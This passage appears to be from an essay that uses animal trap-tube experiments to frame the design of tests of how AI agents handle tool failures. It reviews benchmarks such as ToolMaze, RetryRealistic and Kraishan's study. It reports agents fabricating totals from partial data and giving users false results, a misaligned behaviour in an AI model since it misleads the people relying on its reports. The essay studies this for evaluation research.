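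A better control, available from the beginning, is to move the trap away from the middle of the tube. The food can then be placed so that a push from the end farther from the food drives it into the trap. Rb kept pushing from that end and succeeded in only 20% of these trials. A score so far below chance is positive evidence that Rb followed a rule about distance, as Visalberghi and Limongelli concluded.

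Chimpanzees did better on the same control. In Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), *Comprehension of Cause-Effect Relations in a Tool-Using Task by Chimpanzees*, two of five chimpanzees solved the original tube. With the trap off-centre, one of the two made a single mistake, on its first attempt, and the other made three in 30 trials. The paper concludes that this rules out the distance rule and favours an understanding of cause and effect. A reader might draw a weaker conclusion because of the early mistakes, since a chimpanzee could have used the distance rule on the original tube, lost some food and quickly learned another rule.

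### Two traps in one tube

Seed, Tebbich and colleagues (2006), in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks*, put two traps in the same tube, so neither side was free of a trap. They tested eight rooks, relatives of the crow that don't normally use tools. One side of the food had a working trap, with a black disc sealing its bottom. The other side had a similar trap that could not hold food. In some trials this second trap had its disc at the top, so the food slid across it and out of the end of the tube. In others it had no disc, and the food dropped through to the bird.

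A rook that avoids the harmless trap in this tube pulls its food into the working one. A bird that treats all traps alike therefore gets the food about half the time, whereas it would get it every time in the inverted tube. Seven of the eight rooks learned to avoid the working trap, in 30 to 140 trials, and all seven immediately kept avoiding it when the harmless trap changed from one kind to the other.

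They could still have done this by avoiding any black disc at the bottom of a trap. The next two tubes removed that cue by pairing the two harmless traps. One tube had plugged ends, and the other sat on the shelf so nothing could drop out.

| Tube | Trap on one side | Trap on the other side | Way to get the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, disc at top | Sealed at the bottom | Disc at the top | Across the disc |
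| Training, no disc | Sealed at the bottom | Open | Through the open trap |
| Transfer, ends plugged | Disc at the top | Open | Through the open trap |
| Transfer, tube on the shelf | Disc at the top | Open | Across the disc |

The two transfer tubes contain the same pair of traps, but the rook has to pull away from the black disc in one and towards it in the other. This is close to a symptom-fixed swap, except that the rook can see the plugs and the shelf, so it doesn't need a probe.

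Six of the seven rooks performed at chance on both transfers, with 20 trials on each. One female solved both. Luck is unlikely to explain her success, because a bird that guesses gets at least 15 of 20 right only about 2% of the time, and the probability that any of seven guessing birds would do so on both tubes is about 0.3%. Seed, Tebbich and colleagues suggested that she might still have abstracted a rule without understanding any unseen force. The six failures are harder to interpret, since even the fastest learner had needed 30 trials on the original problem.

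Seed, Hanus and Call report a similar result for eight chimpanzees, which moved the food along a box with their fingers. All eight learned to avoid the working trap, after 66 trials on average, and one passed both transfers. The experienced chimpanzees then quickly solved a trap problem that differed in size, shape, colour and material, while only one of a group of newcomers solved it within 150 trials. So chimpanzees that had failed the plugged and lowered versions had still learned something that did not depend on the look of the original box.

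### What the crows carried over

New Caledonian crows make and use tools in the wild. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews trap-tube experiments that Taylor and colleagues published in 2009. Three of six crows solved the first tube. These three kept succeeding after the experimenters removed conspicuous but irrelevant features, such as a blue rim around the hole. They also stopped avoiding the hole when it was in the roof of the tube.

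The three crows that had solved the tube then solved the trap-table, which differed from the tube in colour, shape and material, according to a statement by the researchers published by Scoop. The three crows that had failed the tube also failed the table, as did eight crows with no experience of the tube. These eleven failures are evidence against the explanation that crows simply dislike holes.

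The three successful crows failed one transfer test, in which the tube had two holes but only the one with a base could trap food. They had learned to keep food away from holes and could not switch to keeping it away from a base. Taylor concludes that they understood a regularity about food and holes but did not infer the role of gravity. The rooks had learned to distinguish a sealed trap from an open one, but they were trained on that problem, while the crows met it as a transfer. The crows' failure therefore shows the limits of what they learned from the first tube, but gives little evidence about what a crow could learn.

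Both simple accounts of an agent's behaviour fit these crows badly. Their response did not depend on the rim, the tube or the material, as it would if they relied on a fixed set of surface cues, but it also did not follow every change in what the trap would do.

### Failures caused by the apparatus

Several animals that failed the trap-tube may have understood it. Pushing food away with a stick is awkward for an ape, so Mulcahy and Call (2006) gave ten great apes a wider tube in which they could also rake the food towards themselves. Nine of the ten preferred to rake. Three solved the task, after 44 trials on average, and all three stopped avoiding the trap when it was inverted.

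The trap-table has a similar problem. Seed, Hanus and Call describe an experiment in which 20 chimpanzees chose at random between two rakes already in position, as most of Povinelli's chimpanzees had. With the same hole and food but a single rake to place themselves, 80% dragged the food from the correct side on their first trial.

Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009), in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, recommend starting with a task that most subjects can learn, then varying its features one by one to see which the animals use. A species that passes one such test may still use a shallow rule elsewhere. Rooks and bonobos learned to pull a disc on a stick into contact with food, but transfer tests showed that they were comparing the lengths of stick on either side and ignoring whether the disc would touch the food.

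### A reliable cue with no causal role

If an animal solves a trap problem only by associating the look of a trap with losing food, it should do almost as well with a picture of the trap in the same place as with a real one. Seed, Hanus and Call tested this with children. They hid the trap box behind a cover and put stickers over the positions of the traps and barriers, so that the stickers showed the correct direction as reliably as the visible traps did. When the traps were visible, four of eight children aged two and a half and all eight aged three and a half solved the problem. No child of those ages solved the covered version in 40 trials, and even at six and a half, only eight of 16 children did.

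Apes behaved similarly when choosing between two strings tied to food, one of them broken. Eight of 12 chimpanzees and bonobos learned to pull the unbroken string when they could see both. None learned to do so in 100 trials when a lid hid the middle of the strings and a broken and an unbroken string were stuck on top of it as a guide. Simple association between appearance and reward does not predict so large a difference. But the covered versions also require the child or ape to treat one object as a sign for another, which young children find hard in other tasks too.

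This control would not transfer well to a language model. Everything the model reads is a sign, so it may learn that code 4017 means "ask the owner" as easily as it learns that from a clear sentence.

### Changing the reward instead of the obstacle

Outcome devaluation and contingency degradation, the two standard tests for habit, don't involve an obstacle. In a 1981 devaluation experiment, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the earned kind and others ill after they ate the free kind. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, those that had come to dislike the earned kind pressed less. The rats had evidently been pressing to get those pellets. Adams reported in 1982 that the effect disappeared after longer training. Rats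 that had earned 500 pellets instead of 100 kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food.

For contingency degradation, suppose a press produces a pellet with probability 0.05 and waiting for a second produces none. If the experimenter now gives free pellets with probability 0.05 in every second without a press, pressing no longer improves the rat's chances. The gain from an action can be written as

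gain = [P(food | act) − P(food | don't act)] × value of the food.

Devaluation lowers the value of the food, and degradation reduces the difference in brackets to zero. Either change should make a goal-directed rat do less of what it was doing. A tired or unwell rat would also do less, so Adams and Dickinson needed the comparison with rats that disliked only the free pellets.

When the cause of a block changes, one action becomes less likely to succeed and another becomes more likely to, so the animal has to switch to a particular alternative. For example, pulling towards the black disc always fails with the plugged tube but always succeeds with the tube on the shelf, and tiredness would not make an animal switch to it.

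The habit experiments have one advantage over the trap-tube experiments. The lever test gives no pellets, so the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing has become a bad idea and has to work it out from what it already knows. A rook in a transfer tube wins or loses food on every trial, so it could learn a new rule during the test, which makes its first few choices the most informative. An experimenter can avoid this problem with a language model by starting each trial in a fresh conversation, provided that the agent keeps no notes between trials.

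### The same safeguards in a test of agents

Suppose an agent has learned that folders marked "sync pending" sometimes lose files. An experimenter then changes the system so that marked folders no longer lose files, and finds that the agent still saves its work in another folder. This test is like the inverted-tube test, because the other folder works just as well.

To copy the rooks' tube, the experimenter could offer only two folders, both marked "sync pending". One loses new files, and the other keeps them but is slow to remove the mark. The agent can tell them apart by checking a sync log. An agent that avoids marked folders has nowhere to save, and one that picks at random loses half its files.

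Following the plugged and lowered tubes, an experimenter could also design trials in which the right choice changes while the log entry stays the same. If the entry is "writes held in memory", the writes might be safe on a server that will stay up but lost on one that is about to restart. The agent must be able to find out about the restart, as the rook could see the plugs. The experimenter can also vary which choice is available without changing the entry, for example by having the other folder accept only small files and giving the agent a large file in one trial and a small one in another.

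The experimenter should also vary features unrelated to the fault, such as the folders' names, their order in the listing and the wording of the mark. These correspond to the blue rim. If the agent always chooses the folder listed first, a fixed order could make it seem to understand the fault or to miss it completely. The trap-table corresponds to a larger change, in which the same fault appears in a different kind of tool, such as a database that holds new records in memory before a restart.

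Povinelli and Henley (2020) doubt that any transfer test of this kind can demonstrate higher-order reasoning in animals. The new task has to be similar enough to the animal's past experience that the animal can make sense of it, yet different enough that past experience alone won't solve it, and they argue that researchers have no principled way to find that balance. The objection is at least as serious for language models, whose training text probably includes many accounts of databases that lost data in a restart. Inventing a service for the test, with its own documentation, would reduce the overlap. An agent could still apply a general rule about unsaved data, as the crows applied one about holes, so the service should include at least one case where that rule gives the wrong answer.

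## Temporary and permanent tool faults

Unlike the rooks, which could see which trap would hold their food, an agent whose tool has just failed usually can't see whether the fault will last. It can often find out by calling the tool again.

An agent planning a trip asks a weather service for a forecast and gets an error. If the service is briefly overloaded, the next call will probably work. If its owner has shut it down, retrying won't help, and the agent should use another service or tell the user that it can't get the forecast. A retry can clear a *temporary fault*, but no retry will clear a *permanent fault*. Whether a fault is temporary or permanent is a good cause to swap, because it determines the remedy and the experimenter can change it while keeping the error message the same.

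After the timeout on the customer's ticket, the agent needed a separate check because resending could do harm. Repeating a forecast request is harmless. A retry solves the problem if the fault is temporary, and in either case it helps distinguish a temporary fault from a permanent one.

### How much a failed retry reveals

Let *p* be the probability that the fault is permanent, and *s* the probability that a single retry clears a temporary fault. After *n* failed retries, the probability that the fault is permanent is

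*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)ⁿ].

In the test suite of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), for example, a retry clears a timeout half the time and never clears "permission denied". With *s* = 0.5 and both kinds of fault equally likely at the start, the probability that the fault is permanent rises to 67% after one failed retry, 80% after two and 89% after three. If temporary faults always clear on the next call, one failed retry shows that the fault is permanent.

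The agent should try again as long as the expected saving exceeds the cost of the call:

(1 − *p*) × *s* × *D* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of a retry and *D* the cost of the alternative that a successful retry would avoid. If the alternative takes five calls and a retry takes one, the first retry is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25 calls, so the agent should make it. After one failure, a second retry is worth only 0.83 calls, so the agent should switch. If the alternative takes 20 calls, the agent should retry up to four times. A goal-sensitive search therefore predicts more than "retry temporary faults". It also predicts that the number of retries will change with the cost of the alternative.

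### ToolMaze

Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, ToolMaze, combines 270 simulated tools, such as weather lookups, unit converters and flight bookings, into 400 base tasks. Most tasks take between five and 11 calls. Each task has one version without faults and four with them. The fault is either *explicit* (the tool returns an error) or *silent* (the tool returns normal-looking but wrong data), and either temporary or permanent. A temporary fault affects only the first call, while a permanent one affects every call to the same tool.

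Retries are safer in ToolMaze than in real life. When a fault occurs, ToolMaze returns a prepared response without running the tool, so if an attempt to send an email returns "Gateway Timeout", the email was not sent. Checking sent mail before retrying is sensible, but in ToolMaze it only adds steps.

The main measure here is the recovery rate. Of the trials where the agent met the fault, this is the share in which it retried a temporary fault successfully, completed another valid path, or stopped when no path was left. The agent gets credit for recovery even if it later fails the task for another reason. This is useful in a swap test because it separates the choice of remedy from general skill.

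A second measure, recovery cost, compares the number of calls an agent made after the fault with the fewest it needed. An agent that needed six calls and made eight scores 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. A failed task always scores 1, so the average doesn't show how many calls were futile retries.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with two prompts. The standard prompt did not mention faults. The failure-aware prompt warned that tools might fail or return odd data, and told the agent to stop and report if no available tool could complete a required step. The average recovery rates with the failure-aware prompt were as follows.

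| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.44% | 38.12% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Zhu and colleagues report that recovery was 53.75 points lower for silent faults than for explicit ones when the fault was temporary, and 20.54 points lower when it was permanent. The silent-fault rates here are the explicit-fault rates minus these differences.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not habitually retry after errors, although the top row looks as if agents retried after any error and succeeded only when a retry happened to be right. In tasks with only one path, where retrying is the only way to recover from a temporary error, it recovered 44% of the time with the standard prompt and 93% with the failure-aware one.

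### Error codes that reveal the cause

The two kinds of explicit fault also differ in their error codes and messages. An appendix lists nine possible errors for temporary faults, with the codes 409, 429, 500, 502, 503 and 504, and 12 for permanent faults, with the codes 402, 403, 404, 410, 451 and 501. No code appears in both lists. Some messages also indicate whether the fault is temporary or permanent, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" and "Tool Permanently Removed".

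In ToolMaze's explicit trials, symptom and cause change together, so an agent could choose the right remedy from a lookup table without any probe. *PALADIN* (2025), a method for making agents recover from tool failures, includes such a table, which matches status codes to corrective actions. After a 503 error, the agent should wait and retry. After an authorization failure, it should not retry, because retrying won't change its permissions.

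In Zhu and colleagues' paper, the main text gives a 404 error as an example of the response to both temporary and permanent faults, which would make a true symptom-fixed swap, but the appendix lists 404 only under permanent faults. The appendix is probably more reliable because it appears to reproduce the benchmark's own code, so the trials probably never include the main text's example of a 404 that clears on the next call.

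This weakens the conclusions we can draw from an agent's successes more than those from its failures. An agent that switches tools after "Tool Permanently Removed" may only have read the message. But reading the message should have been enough to diagnose every permanent explicit fault, and the models still recovered from only 38% of them, so something other than poor diagnosis must account for many of the failures.

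The silent faults come closer to a fair swap. Temporary and permanent ones draw on the same list of nine kinds of corruption, including impossible values, data about the wrong city and a confirmed booking with no booking number. The types of symptom therefore match overall, but the two versions of a single task can still contain different errors, such as a temperature of −50°C in one and a missing booking number in the other, and one may be easier to spot.

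Agents recovered from permanent faults 47% as often as from temporary ones when the fault was explicit, and 63% as often when it was silent. If agents relied on the codes to judge whether a fault would last, that figure should have been lower for silent faults, which have no codes. This is weak evidence against such reliance, because agents often fail to notice silent faults, and the models that do notice them may also be better at finding another route.

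### When the right remedy is harder

An agent in ToolMaze has to repeat one call to recover from a temporary fault, but it may have to find a substitute tool, rebuild part of its plan or abandon the task when the fault is permanent. An agent that diagnoses both kinds of fault equally well could therefore still do worse on permanent faults.

ToolMaze includes tasks of four shapes, which helps separate the effects of diagnosis from those of task difficulty. The table gives average recovery from explicit faults with the failure-aware prompt for the seven models other than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

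| Ways round the fault | Temporary fault | Permanent fault | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent must stop if the fault is permanent | 87% | 29% | 58 points |
| A direct substitute | 79% | 61% | 18 points |
| A different sequence of several tools | 87% | 27% | 60 points |
| A mixture, in a longer task | 66% | 24% | 41 points |

The difference shrinks to 18 points when a direct substitute is available, so much of the overall gap seems to reflect the difficulty of the remedy. Even the 18 points don't cleanly measure diagnosis, because ToolMaze also counts switching to another path as recovery from a temporary fault. An agent that switched after every error would therefore pass both versions.

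Only the single-path tasks call for opposite remedies, and they are scored strictly. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a date-conversion tool fails permanently, and the losing agent keeps calling later tools when it should have stopped. A user who asked for five things might prefer four of them to none. The failure-aware prompt rules out such partial completion, but the standard prompt instructs the agent to complete every part of the request and has no instruction about stopping.

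With the new instruction, GPT-5.5's recovery from permanent errors in tasks with a single path rose from 19% to 86%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 17% to more than 80%. But in tasks that GPT-5.5 could have completed with a different sequence of tools, its recovery fell from 11% to 5%. It may have learned from the prompt to stop after a permanent error even when it could have worked around it. Gemini's recovery from permanent errors in the longest tasks rose from 35% to 41%. Testing only tasks with a single path would have made the two models look about equally good at handling permanent faults.

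### Rate limits that clear and rate limits that don't

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) also labels each type of fault by whether a retry can succeed. Two of these faults suit a symptom-fixed swap. A service imposes a soft rate limit when an agent sends too many requests, and the limit clears after a wait. A hard rate limit means the service has suspended the account. If both returned "Too Many Requests", the agent would have to find out which one it faced.

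Gupta's experiments did not include this comparison, because the hard limit occurs only in the heaviest fault setting and Gupta ran the tests either without faults or at the medium setting. The published procedure also returns an error message if a retry can succeed and altered data if it can't, so an agent could tell from the form of the response whether the fault is temporary, even without any codes.

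The results show that agents can handle one temporary fault better than another. Agents passed 79 of 80 runs with only timeouts and 75 with only soft rate limits. Four runs is a small difference, but Gupta also observed that agents tended to abandon tasks after a rate limit when they should have retried.

Xu and Wu found the same problem in much newer models, and on a far larger scale. When a rate-limit message ended with "Wait before retrying.", the five models recovered in only 6% of trials on average. When the message included an instruction to wait a few seconds and the name of the tool to call again, recovery rose by 82 percentage points. The first message already showed that the fault was temporary. The agents may have understood this and still ended their turn, perhaps because they took "wait" as an instruction to stop for now. So giving up on a temporary fault doesn't prove that the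 agent thought it was permanent.

A retry also doesn't prove that the agent thought the fault was temporary. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail. The models evidently read the error messages, but what the messages meant had little effect on whether they repeated the call. For tool calls, explaining the error made repetition slightly more likely, because the explanation has to mention the tool and its argument again. In program repair, an error report made the model slightly less likely to write the same code.

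### An injector with the right controls and the wrong mix of faults

MCP-Injector, the software from Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues' *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), could vary a fault's persistence while keeping the error message the same. It sits between an agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. A permanent fault affects every later call, a temporary one affects a single call, and an intermittent one comes and goes. The component that produces explicit errors has no setting that depends on persistence, so the error text should be the same in all three cases.

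The experiment had 1,350 runs, covering 25 tasks, two sizes of the open model gpt-oss, three agent frameworks, three repetitions, and three conditions, only one of which included faults. To make the mixture of faults realistic, Iannillo and colleagues based it on bug reports and code discussions from 1,774 public repositories. About 91% of the faults were permanent, 8% intermittent and less than 1% temporary. The imbalance was even greater in the runs, where only nine of the 1,905 faults that fired were temporary or intermittent, far too few to compare with the permanent ones.

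Bug reports probably exaggerate the share of permanent faults, as Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge, because people seldom report an error that disappears on the next try. The share matters for judging the agents because it affects whether they should have retried. If 91% of faults are permanent, a retry clears half of the rest, and the alternative takes five calls, then by the earlier rule the first retry saves only about 0.2 calls on average, less than the one call it uses. An agent that knew this would not retry. The agents in the experiment had no way to know it, and an agent that assumed even odds of a permanent fault would have been right to retry once.

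Faults reduced the average score for task completion from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. This drop should not be read as a measure of poor diagnosis, because a permanent fault affected every tool the agent called. Switching tools could not help, and often the best the agent could do was to tell the user. ToolMaze gives credit for stopping, but the scoring here mostly penalized it. One agent reported that it could not search for nearby places and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero on every measure. Another converted units from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

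Iannillo and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that the agents treated every failure as if it might be temporary. In one run, the agent noted that all three of its tools had denied access, considered stopping, and then kept trying until it ran out of turns. The counts suggest that agents' responses were more varied. After a fault, agents called the same tool again 21% of the time, tried a different tool 57% of the time and stopped calling tools 22% of the time. When they repeated a call, they often changed a parameter, which suggests that they suspected a mistake in their own request rather than a temporary fault, though both diagnoses were wrong here.

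The framework also affected how often agents switched tools. They switched after 68% of faults in a framework that draws up a new plan after each round, and after 33% in the other two. A swap test should therefore use the same framework in both trials, or researchers may attribute the framework's effect to the model.

Turning this experiment into a symptom-fixed swap would mainly require making half the faults temporary and half permanent. The wording of the fault messages would also need checking, because the agents' reasoning repeatedly mentions denied access. That suggests a lasting restriction, which would give an agent good reason to stop.

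### The trials that are missing

None of these three benchmarks deliberately gives a permanent fault a temporary-sounding message. ToolMaze could do this just by swapping its two lists of errors. The table compares an agent that relies only on the message with one that always retries once and then takes another route or stops.

| Fault | Message | Relies on the message | Retries once, then changes course |
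|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | "Service Temporarily Unavailable" | Recovers | Recovers |
| Permanent | "Tool Permanently Removed" | Recovers | Recovers after one wasted call |
| Permanent | "Service Temporarily Unavailable" | Keeps retrying | Recovers after one wasted call |
| Temporary | "Tool Permanently Removed" | Takes a needless detour or stops | Recovers |

ToolMaze covers the first two rows, where both agents recover. The third row is realistic, since a service can be described as temporarily unavailable for weeks. The fourth is less fair, because a message that a tool is permanently gone is usually true, so believing it isn't necessarily bad reasoning.

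A message that fits both causes would avoid this problem. Woo and colleagues sorted errors automatically by their wording but left out 404 because services use it for both temporary and permanent conditions. An experimenter could return the same 404 in both trials and let the tool work on the second call in only one. The agent's behavior could then depend on the cause only after the retry.

The agent in the last column would pass all these trials by following a routine. *PALADIN*'s table contains a similar routine for a 500 error, which is to retry with growing pauses and give up after three or four failures. An experimenter could detect such a routine by varying the costs, as with the habit of checking after every timeout. In ToolMaze, though, a temporary fault always clears on the second call, so an agent never has a reason to retry twice.

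### What the wrong remedy costs

A futile retry in ToolMaze wastes a step. In *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong remedies affect success when no tool is broken but agents repeat their own mistakes across a family of tasks. In simulated household tasks, the agents tried actions that were impossible at that moment. In phone-app tasks, they did not know the necessary procedures. When extracting financial data, they often found the answer but gave it in the wrong format.

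Wang and colleagues diagnosed these problems on practice tasks and chose help to match each one. The household agent received a shortlist of possible actions, the phone agent received instructions for the apps, and the finance agent received worked examples. They compared this matched help with a general recovery guide and with help designed for a different problem.

| Task | No help | Matched help | General guide | Mismatched help |
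|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 40% | 92% | 52% | 52% |
| Phone apps | – | 70% | 62% | 65% |
| Financial data | 38% | 94.5% | 80.5% | 38% |

(The phone tasks had a tighter step limit in this comparison, so the published rate without help is not comparable.)

In the finance tasks, choosing the wrong help instead of the right help lowered accuracy by 57 points. Most of the loss came from not having the right help. The first column shows that the finance agent did about as well with mismatched help as with none, and the household agent did better with it than without. This suggests a milder reading than that of Wang and colleagues, who say that mismatched help actively conflicts with what the agent needs to do. In another test, they took a household agent that already had the general guide and restricted it to 12 randomly chosen actions. This clearly harmed the agent, whose success fell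 from 54% to 25%, below that of an agent with no help.

Knowing what was wrong was not enough either. The unaided agent solved 53 of 134 household tasks, compared with 52 when it had only instructions based on the diagnosis, 58 when it had only the shortlist, and 119 when it had both. Tian and colleagues' agents, by contrast, improved greatly when they learned what was wrong with their tools, presumably because they could already act on the information.

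The comparison in the table also favours matched help, because Wang and colleagues tuned the choice and order of remedies only for that condition. In a fairer test on the household tasks, they tuned a system that could use all the remedies. It succeeded in 98.5% of tasks, compared with 99.3% for the system restricted by diagnosis, a difference that could easily be chance. Diagnosis mainly reduced trial and error, by cutting the number of possible sequences of remedies from 400 to 40. Trial and error worked so well because a checker reported each failure and every new attempt started from a fresh copy of the task. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file does not get a fresh copy.

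## How the visible form of a failure changes what agents do

Suppose an agent has to add up a year's sales from a database, and the connection keeps breaking partway through the query. The agent might receive the rows for January to June with no warning, an empty result, or a message that the data is unavailable. In each case it could get the right total from a spreadsheet copy of the same table. Trials like these form a cause-fixed swap, since only the visible form of the failure changes, and a goal-sensitive search should end at the spreadsheet every time.

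That prediction assumes the agent has equal reason to keep looking in every trial. Here it has more reason to do so after the message, which reveals that data is missing, than after the half-year of rows, which looks like an answer. An experimenter can sometimes change the form of a failure without changing how much it reveals, for example by moving the same sentence to another place in the conversation. More often the new form also adds or removes evidence, so even a good agent may act differently.

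### RetryRealistic

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* uses a test suite called RetryRealistic, which gives agents real files and databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The suite has nine types of fault and 30 tasks, and each task has a second way to reach the answer. Agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each task three times under every applicable type of fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. Another model compared each final answer with the true one and labelled the agent's answer "correct", "fabricated" if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, or "honest failure" if the agent gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable.

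Overall, agents ended 45.6% of runs correctly, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated in 17.3%. When a tool returned partial data, they fabricated in 38.3% of runs and failed honestly in 22.2%. When the operating system refused permission to read a file, they fabricated in 15.3% and failed honestly in 78.1%.

"Fabricated" is a harsh word for some of these answers. One agent received only half the rows of a table, added them up correctly and reported revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The paper calls this *silent ingestion*, in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on that data.

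The comparison between faults changed the agents' options along with what they saw, so it is not yet a cause-fixed swap. The operating system produced the permission errors, so they occurred whichever tool the agent used to open the file, and the test did not let agents change the permission. Only 6.6% of those runs ended correctly. The many honest failures may therefore reflect how little the agents could do rather than how they interpreted the words "permission denied".

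The paper also argues that fabrication does not come from frustrated retrying. With lasting faults, agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs where they retried a failing call at most once, and in 7.0% of runs where they retried three or more times. But the retry count includes only calls that visibly failed, and calls that return partial data don't. Runs with partial data therefore fall mostly in the low-retry group, so the comparison largely reflects the difference between types of fault. The refusals alone provide better support, because their fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

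### One fault with three different returns

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes much closer to a cause-fixed swap. It used 27 tasks in which the fault affected a data source, with the same four models and three runs of each combination. The fault occurred in the same tool, at the same point and for the same length of time, and only the returned content changed.

| Returned content | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
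|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, misleading data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Denial ("unavailable") | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

According to the paper's summary of its main results, agents fabricate when a fault gives them material for a false story and report the problem when a fault shuts them out. The smaller experiment supports only the first half of this claim. Replacing partial data with a denial lowered fabrication by 19.2 points, but honest failures hardly changed and correct answers rose by 18.5 points. On balance, the agents that stopped giving a wrong answer found the right one by another route.

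These agents did far better after a denial than the agents that met a real permission error, of which only 6.6% succeeded, probably because other tools could still reach the data here. If so, the two experiments form an accidental symptom-fixed swap, in which similar refusals had different causes. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed and the figures cover only how runs ended. An agent could have tried the same alternatives in both experiments and succeeded in only one.

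The changed content may have been more than a symptom. The design left the agent's options the same, since every task kept its second route to the answer, but the new content changed what the agent could know. A denial shows that the agent lacks the data. An empty result might be correct, because there may have been no sales. Partial data can look complete, and an agent that sees nothing odd has little reason to take the second route.

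The earlier rule for checking after a timeout applies here too. If one result in 100 is silently truncated, and a wrong total does 20 times as much harm as a check, then checking every normal-looking result prevents on average only a fifth as much harm as it does. An agent that accepts such results may therefore be weighing the odds sensibly. It should check only when something about the result or the stakes raises the expected harm.

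Some of the truncated results did contain a usable clue. When the experimenters removed the agents' written reasoning before each action, fabrication after partial data rose from 38% to 52%, so the agents must have been catching some of these faults when they reasoned. An instruction never to invent missing values cut fabrication after permission errors from 15% to 6%, but not after partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent can follow such an instruction only if it knows a value is missing.

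The effect of content also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, while Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% with partial data and 33% with a denial. Llama-3.1-8B was less sensitive to the difference, but only because it often made up an answer in both cases.

### Noticing a failure and acting on it

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether agents noticed a failure and whether those that did chose the right remedy. Kraishan took 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, from a standard test of tool use and made one call go wrong in each faulted trial. Three faults returned an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool, and an argument rejected as if its parameter had been renamed. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number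 shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with one item dropped. Six models ran 1,920 trials, some without a fault. In 1,694 trials, the fault occurred as planned or none was planned.

A language model judged from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It agreed with a human coder on 86% of the 92 trials both coded. To measure recovery, Kraishan checked whether the files, bookings and other records ended up as they had in a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, which is the baseline for recovery.

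| Fault | Noticed | Recovered | Same tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.85 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.56 |
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | – | 0.01 |

The bottom-left figure is a false-alarm rate, since agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. If they would have reported a problem in 26.8% of the wrong-value trials regardless of the value, then the wrong value itself prompted a report in about 44% of the remaining trials (32.0 out of 73.2). The same calculation gives 88% for explicit errors.

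Kraishan concludes that agents watch for errors and pay less attention to content. That fits the results, and ToolMaze's silent faults show a similar gap in recovery. But some of the wrong values may have been impossible to notice. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is clearly wrong, while a share price that is 20% too high may look plausible. The 58.8% may therefore combine failures of attention with cases where the agent had no evidence of an error. An instruction to check every result did not help the one pair of models that received it, whose detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

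An agent should usually repeat a call after a timeout, correct the call after a parameter is renamed, and find another route when a tool is no longer available. Kraishan recorded whether the next action differed from the failed one, but reports the results only by model family, with the faults combined, so they don't show whether agents' next actions varied with the remedy required.

The faults may not have needed very different remedies either. Each fault occurred once and later calls behaved normally, so repeating the same call should have cleared the "renamed parameter" as well as the timeout. Kraishan also says that no retry could restore the missing tool. This is hard to reconcile with later calls behaving normally, although the drop in recovery suggests that the tool did stay missing.

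If repeating the call cleared both the timeout and the renamed parameter, the two form an unintended cause-fixed swap. Agents took 0.53 extra steps after the timeout and 1.85 after the renamed parameter. They presumably spent the difference looking for the right parameter name, prompted by the error message. A searching agent that believed the message would also have looked for the name.

The fourth column also seems to show the agents adjusting, since they persisted with a tool less often when it was missing than when it had timed out. But timing could explain this difference, because timeouts typically occurred at the second step and missing tools at the fifth, when fewer calls remained. There is also no comparable figure for fault-free trials, in which using one tool three times in a row may be normal.

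Three of the models were reasoning versions of the other three. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered no better. Kraishan sees a split between noticing and acting. Part of this split may come from the measure, which counts any different action as a change of plan, even when an agent overlooks a wrong value and moves on to its next step.

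Recovery after wrong values was close to the baseline, but the recovery measure covers only the state of the files and bookings. An agent could leave these in order and still tell the user something false.

### The next action after a false record

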